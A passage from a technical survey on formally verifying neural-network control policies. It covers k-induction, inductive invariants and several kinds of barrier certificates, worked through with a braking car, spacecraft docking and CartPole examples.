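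*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reports that docking takes 50 steps or more on average, too many for a verifier that needs a copy of the network for each step. Mandal and colleagues therefore looked for properties that would imply docking and hold over a few steps, such as the craft getting closer to its target. Counterexamples to these properties clustered in a cone-shaped region where the craft is nearly level with the target along one axis. From there the craft needs elaborate manoeuvres and often spirals, so its distance from the target may grow before it shrinks. Mandal and colleagues concluded that these counterexamples make k-induction less practical.

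A companion study, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), had more success with a weaker property, which requires only that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. The study measured distance as the sum of the two coordinates' absolute values, and speed in the same way, because solvers handle absolute values more easily than square roots.

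This property is enough to show that the craft can't keep away from its target forever. If it never got closer, its speed would have to fall by more than ε again and again. As with the braking car, that can't continue indefinitely. In the verified region the speed, measured this way, starts at no more than 0.4 metres per second, and it can't be negative. If ε were 0.01, there could be fewer than 40 such falls before the distance had to decrease.

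Along each axis, the verified region extended 25 metres from the target and included velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second. The researchers divided it into 25 parts and split a part further whenever the solver ran out of time, ending with 71 parts. The solver proved the property in all of them. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Run times ranged from 0.02 seconds to about 72 minutes, with a median of less than 2 seconds. The parts close to the target, where the other properties had failed, needed the most splitting and the most time.

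The proof succeeded only after the researchers had replaced the original policy. That network had two layers of 256 units, and in many parts of the region the solver found counterexamples for every k it tried. In one of them, the craft starts less than a metre from the target and almost at rest, drifts steadily away, and turns around only after many steps. The researchers then changed the training to make verification easier:

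- They reduced each layer to 20 units and used ReLU units, which the solver can handle exactly.
- They started training episodes within 5 metres of the target instead of 150.
- They removed the craft's current speed and speed limit from the network's inputs, since reacting to them could make its path irregular.
- They rewarded the network for reducing the same measure of distance that the property uses.

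From the same starting point, the retrained craft flies almost straight to the target. Both studies describe much the same changes to training, so retraining alone probably doesn't explain why k-induction worked in one and not the other. The choice of property must have mattered too. Weakening the property helped because this check assumes nothing about earlier states. In the handbrake example, strengthening it helped because the solver could assume the property as well as having to prove it.

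The weaker property shows that the craft eventually moves towards the target, but not that it arrives. To prove arrival, Mandal and colleagues would also need to show that once the craft is approaching, it keeps getting closer by some minimum amount, and they left this to future work. The argument also has a gap at the edge of the region. A craft that is 25 metres away and moving outwards is outside the region one step later, where the solver has checked nothing. To close this gap, somebody would have to prove that the craft stays inside or verify the property further out.

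The speed limit is a safety property in the strict sense, and ordinary induction seems well suited to it. The craft's total speed may not exceed 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance. For k = 1, the check is that a craft within its limit now will still be within it at the next step. The certificate study describes this check but reports no result for it. Simulations show why a proof would be valuable. Of seven network sizes tested on 4,000 runs each, all but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs. The share of runs that stayed within the speed limit varied from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size. Even the networks at 100% were tested only from sampled starting points.

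The researchers also tried to propagate sets of states, with less success. They couldn't find a sequence of sets that led forwards from the starting states and ended inside the docking area. They also had difficulty computing large enough sets of earlier states when they worked backwards from the docking area. In a third attempt, they divided the positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If no chain of arrows formed a loop or left the grid, the craft would have to dock. But a chain can enter a cell at one state and continue from a different one, so the grid contained loops and escape routes that no real craft would follow, and using smaller cells didn't remove them.

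Switching to polar coordinates didn't help either. The distance to the target becomes a single variable, which makes the property much simpler to write down, but the equations of motion become so complicated that the researchers gave up on verifying them. They eventually proved both docking and the speed limit with Lyapunov barrier certificates.

### Policies with memory

The networking and docking policies base each action only on their current inputs. A recurrent network, such as the lunar lander's controller, also keeps an internal memory that it updates at every time step, so it may respond differently to the same observation at different times. An inductive proof has to include this memory in the state, so the inductive step must cover every combination of physical situation and memory contents, including memory contents that no real run would produce.

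Hosseini and colleagues verified recurrent policies with no limit on the number of steps. One of their two searches for a safety proof is closely related to k-induction, though they didn't use that name. It starts with all physical states and all policy memories, safe or not, and computes where the closed loop could be after one step, two steps and so on. If only safe states remain after some number of steps, and the earlier steps from the permitted starts are also safe, the policy is safe forever. The other search works outwards from the permitted starts and stops when a step adds no new states, as described for reachable sets above.

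A system that passes the search from all states also satisfies the inductive step for some k, but a system can satisfy the inductive step without passing the search. The braking car never passes the search, because a car that has hit the wall stays there, so if we start from all states, crashed ones remain after any number of steps. k-induction succeeds at k = 31 because it considers only chains that begin with safe states. The search from all states therefore suits policies that can recover from any state in the model, while k-induction can also handle systems in which some mistakes are permanent.

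The test of unbounded safety was CartPole, with the pole starting upright at the centre of the track. The cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, and the pole's angle had to stay below a bound, for which the researchers tried four values from 4.5 to 18 degrees. They trained three policies:

- A network with one layer of 16 recurrent units violated the requirement for all four bounds, and the verifier discovered this in less than three seconds each time.
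- A network with two layers of 16 units satisfied it for all four, and each proof took between 5 and 12 seconds.
- A network with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, and some of the checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The last two networks have the same number of recurrent units, so size alone doesn't determine how difficult a policy is to verify. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole's motion, because the real equations contain sines and cosines, which the verifier can't handle. Extending the proofs to the real equations would require bounding the approximation error and showing that the proofs still hold with that error included.

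## How is an invariant found and proved for a neural policy?

The safety proof for the braking car needed 31-step induction, but one step was enough once we also required the car to be further from the wall than its braking distance. The states that satisfy this stronger property form an inductive invariant, which is a set of safe states that contains every permitted starting state and that the closed loop never leaves.

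### Three conditions and one step

To prove that a set of states I is an inductive invariant, we have to check three conditions, which Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, call "init", "safe" and "induction":

- **Start.** I contains every permitted starting state.
- **Safety.** I contains no unsafe state.
- **Step.** From any state in I, every possible next state is also in I.

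The start condition ensures that a run begins in I, and the step condition ensures that it stays there, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. None of the conditions depends on how long the policy runs. The step condition covers one time step, so a solver needs only one copy of the network.

For the braking car, let I be the set of states in which d exceeds the braking distance, v(v + 1)/2. As before, the car may start at any distance from 466 to 500 and any speed from 0 to 30.

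- **Start.** The longest braking distance is 465, at speed 30, and every permitted start is at least 466 units from the wall.
- **Safety.** A braking distance is never negative, so d > 0 everywhere in I.
- **Step.** If v = 0, nothing changes. If v is at least 1, the new distance is d − v, which is greater than v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2. This is the braking distance at the new speed, v − 1, so the new state is in I.

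The 31-step proof depended on the top speed and would need k = 61 if the designers allowed speeds up to 60. The step condition above holds at every speed, so we would only need to recheck the start condition, which would require every start to be more than 1,830 units from the wall. The invariant compares two numbers in the current state and needs no history.

This I is the car's largest invariant, since every state outside it leads to a crash. A proof can also use a smaller set, as long as it contains all reachable states and satisfies the step condition. The set of all states with d > 0 is too large, because it includes states that lead to a crash. Zhu and colleagues found the same with a pendulum that a controller balances upright. The designers allowed angles of up to 90 degrees, but the invariant covers a much smaller region, presumably because the pendulum can't recover from some of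 the allowed states outside it.

### Barrier certificates

When states are real-valued, a convenient way to describe an invariant is with a function B that assigns a number to each state. The invariant is the set of states where B is 0 or less. Zhu and colleagues require:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted start s
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- B(s′) ≤ B(s) whenever the closed loop can go from s to s′ in one step

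B is positive in every unsafe state, but it starts at or below 0 and never rises, so the run can't reach an unsafe state. A function that meets these requirements is called a barrier certificate. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) applies a continuous-time version to systems with learned parts. This version requires B to be falling wherever B = 0, so no run can cross that boundary from the inside.

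For the braking car, B = v(v + 1)/2 − d + 1 is a barrier certificate. Its value stays constant during a run because each step reduces the distance and the braking distance by the same amount. A car that starts at distance 466 and speed 30 has B = 0 at every step. The car that starts at 460 has B = 6 at every step, including the first 27, during which a bounded check finds nothing wrong.

In principle, every safe system of this kind has a barrier certificate, because setting B to 0 on the reachable states and 1 on all others satisfies the three inequalities. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) describes the existence of a certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But as with the strengthened properties in k-induction, it is hard to find one that someone can write down and check.

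The rule that B never rises is stricter than the argument needs, since it would be enough that B never goes from 0 or below to above 0. But Zhu and colleagues point out that any weighted average of two functions that satisfy the strict rule also satisfies it, so they can use fast convex solvers to search for B.

### Letting the function rise for a while

Many safe policies make things slightly worse before they make them better, and for those a simple B may rise before it falls. A k-inductive barrier certificate allows this. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a number of steps k and a limit ε on how much B may rise per step. If x₁ is the state one step after x, and xₖ the state k steps after it, the requirements are:

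- B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted start x
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state x
- B(x₁) ≤ B(x) + ε whenever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε
- B(xₖ) ≤ B(x) whenever B(x) ≤ 0

The last inequality implies that B is at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. Between one of these steps and the next, B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε. B is higher than that in every unsafe state.

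Suppose a car's state is its sideways position p and its sideways velocity h, in a lane that extends 1 unit to either side of the centre. Each step adds h to p, and the network then sets h to the negative of the new p. The car starts with p and h both between −0.5 and 0.5. If it starts at p = 0.5 and h = 0.5, it moves to the edge of the lane, at p = 1 and h = −1, then returns to the centre and stays there.

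A natural choice is B = max(|p|, |h|) − 0.5. This isn't an ordinary barrier certificate, because in the run above it goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.5. But it works with k = 2 and ε = 0.5. From any state with B ≤ 0 it rises by at most 0.5, after two steps it is always at its minimum, and outside the lane it is greater than 0.5. (For k = 2, Wooding and colleagues need the limit on the rise only where B ≤ 0.)

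This car also has an ordinary certificate, B = max(|p|, |p + h|) − 1, which uses both the current position and the position one step ahead. Increasing k therefore lets us use a simpler function, but the verification problem then has more steps.

The conditions above require no separate check of the first k steps, because the limit on each rise covers them. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a form closer to ordinary k-induction. This form requires that B is at most some γ in the first k states of every run, that k states in a row with B ≤ δ always lead to another such state, and that B is at least η on unsafe states, where γ ≤ δ < η. It needs k base cases, but B may rise by any amount in a single step as long as it stays at or below δ.

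Limiting how much B can rise per step is not enough to prove safety over an unbounded horizon. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (Hu, Lopata and colleagues, 2025) also describes a certificate for a fixed horizon T. If B is at most γ at the start, rises by at most δ per step, and is at least λ on unsafe states, then the system is safe for T steps provided that γ + δT < λ. This proof does not extend to an unlimited number of steps because the rises can keep adding up. The k-inductive version prevents that by requiring B to be no higher after k steps.

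### Computing sets until they close

Murali, Trivedi and Zamani note in *Closure Certificates* (2023) that strengthening a property until it is inductive takes human ingenuity. Researchers have automated parts of the search for an invariant in several ways.

One way to find an invariant is to compute sets of reachable states until a step adds no new ones. The union of the sets is then an inductive invariant. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses this approach and describes its method as the first to verify neural policies for unlimited time.

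One method describes each set of states with a template polyhedron. A template is a fixed list of directions, each a combination of state variables, such as "position of the car in front minus position of the car behind". For each direction, a solver calculates the largest value the combination can have after the next step, and these limits together define a polyhedron. The solver's problem includes the whole network, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit, and each action the network might choose is handled as a separate case. If the equations of motion are nonlinear, a table of intervals replaces them, which makes the limits somewhat looser.

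The choice of directions matters a lot, as their cruise-control task shows. A car in front drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy controls the car behind, which accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The distance between the cars must stay positive.

Boxes fail because they discard the distance between the cars, so they soon include crashes that can't happen. Octagons keep the distance because they also bound sums and differences of variables. But both cars keep moving forwards, so each new octagon is further down the road and never fits inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues designed a template that includes the distance between the cars and their difference in speed but leaves out their positions on the road. With that template, the new sets eventually fit inside the earlier ones.

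They did something similar for CartPole by leaving out the cart's position. They proved that the pole's angle never exceeds 12 degrees, but did not limit how far the cart could roll. Hosseini and colleagues also required the cart to stay near the centre of the track.

The table shows how many policies the method proved safe within 300 seconds each. The last two columns are averages over the successful proofs.

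| Task | Proved safe | Steps until the sets closed | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball, octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

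These networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, or 32 for the bouncing ball, and no system had more than six variables. Still, the proofs cover longer runs than the policies experienced in training, where episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps, or 8,000 for CartPole. An invariant that a computer builds piece by piece can also be large. For cruise control with exact sensors, it was a union of 610 polyhedra on average.

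The sensor noise in the fourth row is an error of up to 0.05 in the distance and speed that the network receives. The results don't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the policies remain safe with this noise. When the computed sets touch an unsafe state, the procedure ends without deciding whether the policy is safe, because the sets may include states that the system can't reach. A policy also counts as unproved if the procedure runs out of time. Noise makes both outcomes more likely, because if a reading could fall on either side of the line between braking and accelerating, the verifier has to follow both actions. Some of the 17 unproved policies may well be unsafe, but showing this would require finding a run with permitted sensor errors that ends in a crash.

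### Proving a simpler program instead

Zhu and colleagues found that the network verifiers of the time could not handle neural controllers over an infinite horizon with complex dynamics. Their tool therefore generates a simple program that imitates the network, and finds an invariant for that program, leaving the network out of the proof.

The program computes its action as a weighted sum of the state variables. For the pendulum, the action is −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. A random search chose these weights to make the program act like the network in simulated runs, and it heavily penalized reaching an unsafe state. The tool then takes B to be a polynomial, usually of degree 4, with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the three inequalities.

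If the solver finds none, the tool picks a smaller region around one starting state and tries again with new weights. Once that succeeds, it looks for a starting state that the invariant doesn't cover and repeats the process there. The final program has a branch for each invariant. It checks the invariants in order and uses the weights for the first one that contains the current state. The union of the invariants is also an invariant, because each set of weights keeps the state inside its own region. When the designers allowed the pendulum to lean by only 23 degrees, the tool needed three branches.

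The tool succeeded on all 15 benchmarks, which have 2 to 18 state variables, taking between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes on each. The networks had 440 to 1,200 hidden units, many more than the policies that Bacci and colleagues verified. Their size hardly matters here because the solver never has to analyze the networks.

However, the proof doesn't apply to the network. In simulation, the pendulum network broke the 23-degree limit in 60 of 1,000 runs. Engineers could deploy the program instead, but it performs worse. On CartPole, the program took 1,913 steps on average to reach a steady state, compared with 681 for the network with the program as a backup.

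### Learning the certificate

A neural network can also represent the function B, which removes the restriction to polynomials. The usual procedure alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network to satisfy the inequalities at a set of sampled states. The verifier then searches the whole state space for a state that violates them. If it finds one, that state is added to the training set and the learner trains the network again.

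The second half of this loop is essential because, as Wooding and colleagues stress, a candidate may satisfy every inequality at the sampled states and still violate one elsewhere. An unverified certificate is therefore only evidence of safety, like successful test runs, even though it looks like a proof.

The docking spacecraft that resisted k-induction is a good test of this approach. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller together with a certificate V that has to satisfy three requirements, for some numbers α > β and ε > 0:

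- V(x) ≤ β for every permitted start x
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x
- V falls by at least ε in each step from a state with V(x) ≤ β, unless the craft has already docked

V can't rise from β to α, so the craft stays safe. V also has a lower limit, so, like the braking car's speed, it can't keep falling forever, and the craft must eventually dock. This makes V a Lyapunov barrier certificate, which proves liveness as well as safety. The proof gives no useful deadline, though. Mandal and colleagues set ε to one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

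The controller had only two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30, but verification was still hard. With standard training, only one certificate passed within the 12-hour limit, and it covered starts within 1 metre of the target along each axis. The researchers then fixed the values of V in advance for docked and unsafe states, so the network had less to learn. This extended the range to 3 metres, but no further.

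Chaining several certificates together worked much better. The first controller and certificate cover starts close to the target. Each later pair only has to bring the craft from further out into the region covered by the previous certificate. Five stages covered starts up to 11 metres away along each axis and took a little over 5.7 hours in total. The argument is an induction with the innermost region as the base case, but each new stage requires a new controller and a new proof, so it covers only the distances reached by the stages verified so far.

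The loop needs a model that the verifier can analyze, which engineers don't always have. Wooding and colleagues build one from data by assuming that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms, such as x, x² or sin x, with unknown weights. A single recorded run with enough variety then determines the model, and the verifier can check the certificate against it. The guarantee holds only if the known terms include every term in the true dynamics and the measurements have no noise, though the researchers expect that the method can be extended to noisy data.

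*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) used neural invariants to verify digital hardware designs. Once trained, the network needs only a one-step check over all states. On a set of 634 tasks, the method was faster than leading tools on 61% of those that combined safety and liveness, but it only matched them on pure safety. The conventional tools are decades old and very good at finding invariants for circuits, but they struggle with neural policies, so learning may still have an advantage there.

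### Using order to check only the corners

Most of these methods need steeply more computation as the number of state variables grows. Alavi and colleagues avoid this for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or disturbance never lowers any variable of the next state. In a traffic network, for example, more cars on one stretch of road now never means fewer cars anywhere a moment later. Their approach also requires that raising a variable in an unsafe state never makes the state safe.

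The braking car is monotone if we describe it by its speed and how close it is to the wall. If one car is at least as fast and at least as close as another, it still will be at the next step. The worst of the 1,085 permitted starts is therefore distance 466 with speed 30. The run from that start ends safely, so the runs from all the others do too.

Alavi and colleagues prove that every safe monotone system with this kind of unsafe set has a certificate B that is also monotone. To check the step condition with k = 1, they divide the state space into boxes. If B is above the limit δ at a box's lowest corner, the whole box lies outside the invariant and needs no check. Otherwise, they simulate one step from the highest corner under the largest disturbance. If B is at most δ afterwards, it is also at most δ after a step from any other state in the box. They can therefore prove the condition for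 infinitely many states with a finite number of simulated steps, which ordinary sampling can't do.

They built a type of neural network that is monotone by design and trained it on these corner checks. If the training error reaches exactly zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verifier. Some of their results:

| System | State variables | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey model | 2 | 9 | 5 s |
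| Predator–prey model | 100 | 107 | 10 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Ribosome flow model | 500 | 8,001 | 62 min |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 min |

By comparison, a learner-verifier method took 48 seconds on the two-variable predator–prey model and found no certificate within 12 hours on the three-variable version. The traffic result used k = 50,000. A larger k allows coarser boxes, so a long induction can be worthwhile when each step is a simulation that takes little compute, rather than another copy of the network in a solver's problem.

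These are by far the largest systems in this section, but the method is hard to apply to an arbitrary learned policy. Suppose the braking car's network coasted when the wall was far away and braked only when it was near. If two cars had the same speed, the one closer to the wall would be slower after the next step, which breaks the order. When Alavi and colleagues train a controller, they make it monotone too, so that the method applies. They also note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may have unsafe runs that the original doesn't, so the check could become inconclusive again.

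### Guessing the right shape

All these methods require someone to choose the kind of invariant before the search begins. If the search fails, that choice may have been wrong. Hu and colleagues note that if their method finds no certificate of the chosen form, the system isn't necessarily unsafe.

Suppose we look for an invariant of the braking car with a straight boundary, d > a·v + b, where distances can be real numbers. At speed v, each step reduces the distance by v and the right-hand side by a, so a must be at least the car's top speed. If that is 30, the best such invariant is d > 30v. It covers a car at speed 30 only if the car starts more than 900 units from the wall, although 466 would be enough. To cover all the permitted starts, we need a curved boundary or one made of several straight pieces. One quadratic inequality is enough, but someone who doesn't know the formula for braking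 distance might not think to try it.

A more flexible shape isn't always better. Zhu and colleagues varied the degree of their polynomials and recorded how long verification took, with a limit of two hours:

| System | State variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | none found | 23 s | 24 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | none found | 24 s | 25 s |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 173 s | 540 s | none found |

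Degree 2 is too simple for the pendulum and the self-driving car. Degree 8 is too complicated for the platoon, because a polynomial in 16 variables has up to 735,471 terms at that degree, compared with 153 at degree 2. Degree 4 works for all three, though nobody could have known that in advance.

Researchers have tried to make the choice less critical. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces the single function with a set of functions that together form a proof, so each can be simpler. Neural certificates are even more flexible, but someone has to choose their size, and larger ones are harder to verify.

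### A proof about the model

Like the earlier proofs, an invariant is only as reliable as the equations in its model. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the pendulum's equations with polynomials and modeled its motion in steps of 0.01 seconds. They acknowledge that this stepping method can be inaccurate when the dynamics are highly nonlinear. The step length can also affect the result. Bacci and colleagues checked six CartPole policies with two step lengths and proved four safe with the shorter one but only three with the longer.

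The proof has to be redone when the physical system changes. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on their cart by 15 centimetres and kept the old network, which failed in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs. Their tool took 239 seconds to find a new program and invariant, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size. This is quick enough for a planned change, but someone has to know that the pole is longer.

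The braking car's invariant can fail after a single step that the model doesn't allow. Suppose the brakes slip once, on the first step, at speed 30, so the car moves 30 units closer to the wall without slowing down. The permitted starts at that speed are the 35 distances from 466 to 500. After the slip, only the cars that started at 496 or more are still in the invariant, and all the others will hit the wall.

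## What do irregular dynamics add to the proof?

The proof for the braking car assumes that every step takes one unit off the speed, so a single brake failure can invalidate it. Dynamics are irregular when no fixed rule on the modelled state determines what can happen next. Delays, mode switches, rare events, wear and hidden variables all make dynamics irregular. Induction can still prove such systems safe, but someone first has to find the premise that no longer holds and add the missing variable, condition or base cases.

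### A car whose brakes may fail once

Suppose the brakes can fail on at most one step of a run. On that step, the car moves forward by v and keeps its speed. Distance and speed then no longer determine whether a car is safe, because a car whose brakes have already failed once needs less room than one whose brakes may still fail. We therefore add to the state a counter j, the number of failures that can still occur. It is 1 at the start and drops to 0 when the brakes fail.

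A failure at speed v costs the car v extra units of distance, so the worst time for it is immediately, while the car is fastest. This suggests the invariant

d > v(v + 1)/2 + jv

For a moving car, the step condition has two cases:

- **The brakes work.** The new distance, d − v, is greater than v(v − 1)/2 + jv. That is at least v(v − 1)/2 + j(v − 1), the bound for the new speed.
- **The brakes fail.** This requires j = 1, so the new distance is greater than v(v + 1)/2, the bound for the same speed with no failures left.

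At speed 30, the bound rises from 465 to 495. Only the last five of the 35 permitted starting distances at that speed (466 to 500) are still safe, so the designers have to forbid the others.

The k required to prove d > 0 by k-induction rises from 31 to 32. A car that starts at distance 495 and speed 30, and whose brakes fail at once, passes through 31 safe states before it crashes. But every car now stops within 31 steps, so the last of 32 safe states in a row has speed 0. The same reasoning works for any fixed number of failures:

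| Failures possible | Distance must exceed (speed 30) | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 31 |
| 1 | 495 | 32 |
| 2 | 525 | 33 |
| 10 | 765 | 41 |
| Unlimited | no distance is enough | no k is enough |

In the last row, a car at speed 1 and distance k can pass through k safe states and then hit the wall, for any k. Extra distance doesn't help either, because a car that never slows down eventually reaches any wall. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for rare events in general, where worst-case methods either miss the events or become far too pessimistic. Here, a model without failures leaves out the danger, but if the model allows unlimited failures, every moving car is unsafe.

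*Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) builds a counter of this kind into a barrier certificate. Its function B depends on the state and on the number of events so far. B must not rise on an ordinary step, when the count stays the same, or on an event step, when the count changes by 1. For the car, B = v(v + 1)/2 + jv − d + 1 meets both conditions. While the car is moving, B falls by j when the brakes work and stays the same when they fail.

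Murali and colleagues use the counter to prove that an event happens at most a certain number of times, and they raise the limit if the search for a certificate fails. That works when the state determines the event, such as entering a region. The car's distance and speed don't determine when its brakes fail, so the limit of one failure is an assumption that has to come from people who know the brakes.

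### Delays and the number of base cases

A delay breaks the premise that the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a car reacts so slowly that its sideways position at step n is half its position at step n − 2. Its lane extends 1 unit to either side of the centre. If the car was in its lane two steps ago, it is in its lane now, so the inductive step holds. But a check of step 0 alone proves only the even steps:

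| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The car is outside its lane at steps 1 and 3. Checking another hundred even steps would not reveal this, because the even and odd steps form two separate chains. In general, if the proof of case n uses case n − p, there are p chains and each needs its own base case, which is why the coin argument needed four.

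Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Krasovskii-Based Approach for Safety Controller Design*, study systems in which the next state depends on the current state and on the state h steps before it. Because the next state depends on one h + 1 steps earlier, they require a starting history of h + 1 permitted states. As in strong induction, the current state must be safe whenever the previous h states were safe. They note that it isn't enough to exclude histories in which every state is unsafe.

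Treating the whole history as one large state takes a lot of computation. With two state variables and a delay of 10, the solver would have to handle 22 variables. Akbarzadeh and colleagues instead use a certificate that adds up a term for the current state and smaller, similar terms for the earlier ones. For the slow car above, one such sum, B, is the square of its current position plus half the square of its previous position. B never rises, because its next value is half the square of the current position plus a quarter of the square of the previous one. If both starting positions are within 0.8 of the centre, B starts at 0.96 or less. B exceeds 1 whenever the car is outside its lane, so the car stays in its lane forever.

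With this form of certificate, the size of the solver's problem doesn't depend on the delay. The method produces polynomial controllers, not neural networks, and it requires a known, constant delay. The guarantee no longer holds if the system leaves the region the model covers.

### Mode switches and contacts

A system with modes follows different rules at different times. Suppose each braking step reduces the car's speed by 2 on a dry road but only by 1 on a wet road. Stopping from speed 30 takes a distance of 240 on the dry road and 465 on the wet one, and each road has its own invariant. A car at distance 300 and speed 30 is inside the invariant for the dry road, but it will crash if the road becomes wet at that moment.

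The proof therefore needs an invariant for each mode, and it must show that the state after any possible switch lies in the new mode's invariant. If the road can become wet at any time, the car has to keep the longer distance even while the road is dry. If only the last 100 units are wet, the car can keep a shorter distance on the dry part, but if it enters the wet part at distance 100, its speed must be at most 13, because stopping takes 91 units from speed 13 and 105 from speed 14.

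*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang et al., 2026) applies jump conditions to neural controllers that meet a new obstacle after deployment. The controller already has a barrier certificate, but its unsafe set doesn't include the obstacle. The method draws a box around the obstacle, with some margin, and searches for a second certificate that is valid inside the box. The original policy and certificate still apply outside it. The verifier then computes where the system can enter or leave the box and checks that the certificate's value doesn't rise at either crossing.

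The search first tries to adapt the old certificate without changing the policy. If that fails, it changes both the policy and the certificate inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both there. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the method succeeded in every case and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining the whole controller failed in most cases and, where it succeeded, took 17.3 times as long on average. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. The method takes the obstacle's position as given, so the guarantee depends on the robot's perception. The repair is also too slow for an obstacle that the robot will reach in two seconds.

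Robots that touch things can have a very large number of modes. Each foot can be off the ground, gripping it or sliding, so a robot with four feet has up to 81 modes. *Stabilization of Complementarity Systems via Contact-Aware Controllers* (2020) avoids enumerating them by using a controller and certificate in which each contact contributes a separate term.

Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply the same kind of model to neural controllers, because ReLU units behave mathematically like contacts. The gap between a foot and the ground and the force between them are never negative, and at least one of the two is always 0. If a ReLU unit has input x and output y, then y and y − x are also never negative, and at least one of them is always 0. So a single set of equations and inequalities can describe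 both the robot and its network. The proofs concern stability, the tendency to settle at a resting point, but a system can pass through an unsafe state before it settles.

The method in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also proves stability. It learns one neural function per mode, and it found suitable functions for examples with three modes and two state variables. These examples allow switches only within small squares of the state space, which limits where the jump conditions must hold.

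A policy can itself introduce switches. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, study controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. Their verifier, ReachECO, follows boxes of states forward and splits them at the cell borders. It also bounds the motion between decisions, so it doesn't miss a crash between them. As with other methods that compute reachable sets, the proof covers every horizon once a step adds no new states.

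When a box reaches an unsafe state, the cause may be an action taken many steps earlier. ReachECO first looks for a different action just before the failure. If none works, it moves back one step and searches for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer, and so on. It then changes the controller only in the affected cells. Kresse and colleagues used this method to repair unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a car moving in two dimensions. For tasks with a goal, their guarantee assumes that the system stays safe after reaching the goal. They also note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

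### Events on a schedule

Suppose the brakes test themselves on every tenth step and don't slow the car on that step. The safe distance then depends on when the next test is due. If a test has just finished, a car at speed 30 will be going at speeds 21, 12 and 3 during the next three tests, which adds 36 units to its braking distance, for a total of 501. If a test is due immediately, the tests happen at speeds 30, 21, 12 and 3, and the braking distance is 531. A designer who started every simulation just after a test might approve a starting distance of 510, but a car that started there just before a test would crash.

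Distance and speed alone don't determine the next state here, but they do when combined with a clock that counts from 0 to 9. The base cases then have to cover every clock value at which a run may begin. If the inductive step compares each time step with the one at the same clock value in the previous cycle, it reaches back ten time steps and needs ten base cases, one for each clock value.

Long cycles make this computationally demanding. For an event that happens once a day, a controller that makes ten decisions a second needs a clock with 864,000 values.

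### Drift and moving obstacles

If the dynamics drift, the proof can no longer assume that a step proved today will still hold next year. Suppose the car's brakes wear, so that on trip n each braking step takes 1 − n/1000 off the speed. At trip 100 it takes off 0.9, and stopping from speed 30 takes 515.1 units of distance. A starting distance above 515.1 is therefore safe for the first 100 trips. No distance is safe for all trips, because the brakes eventually stop working. But if a mechanic replaces the pads every 100 trips, the braking effect never falls below 0.9, and a proof that uses this bound covers every trip.

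The proof can use a time-indexed invariant instead of a bound. This invariant assigns a set of safe states to each step. The starting states must lie in the first set, and every step from a state in one set must lead to a state in the next. A finite list of sets proves safety only for the steps it covers. To cover every horizon, the sets must repeat or follow a general formula.

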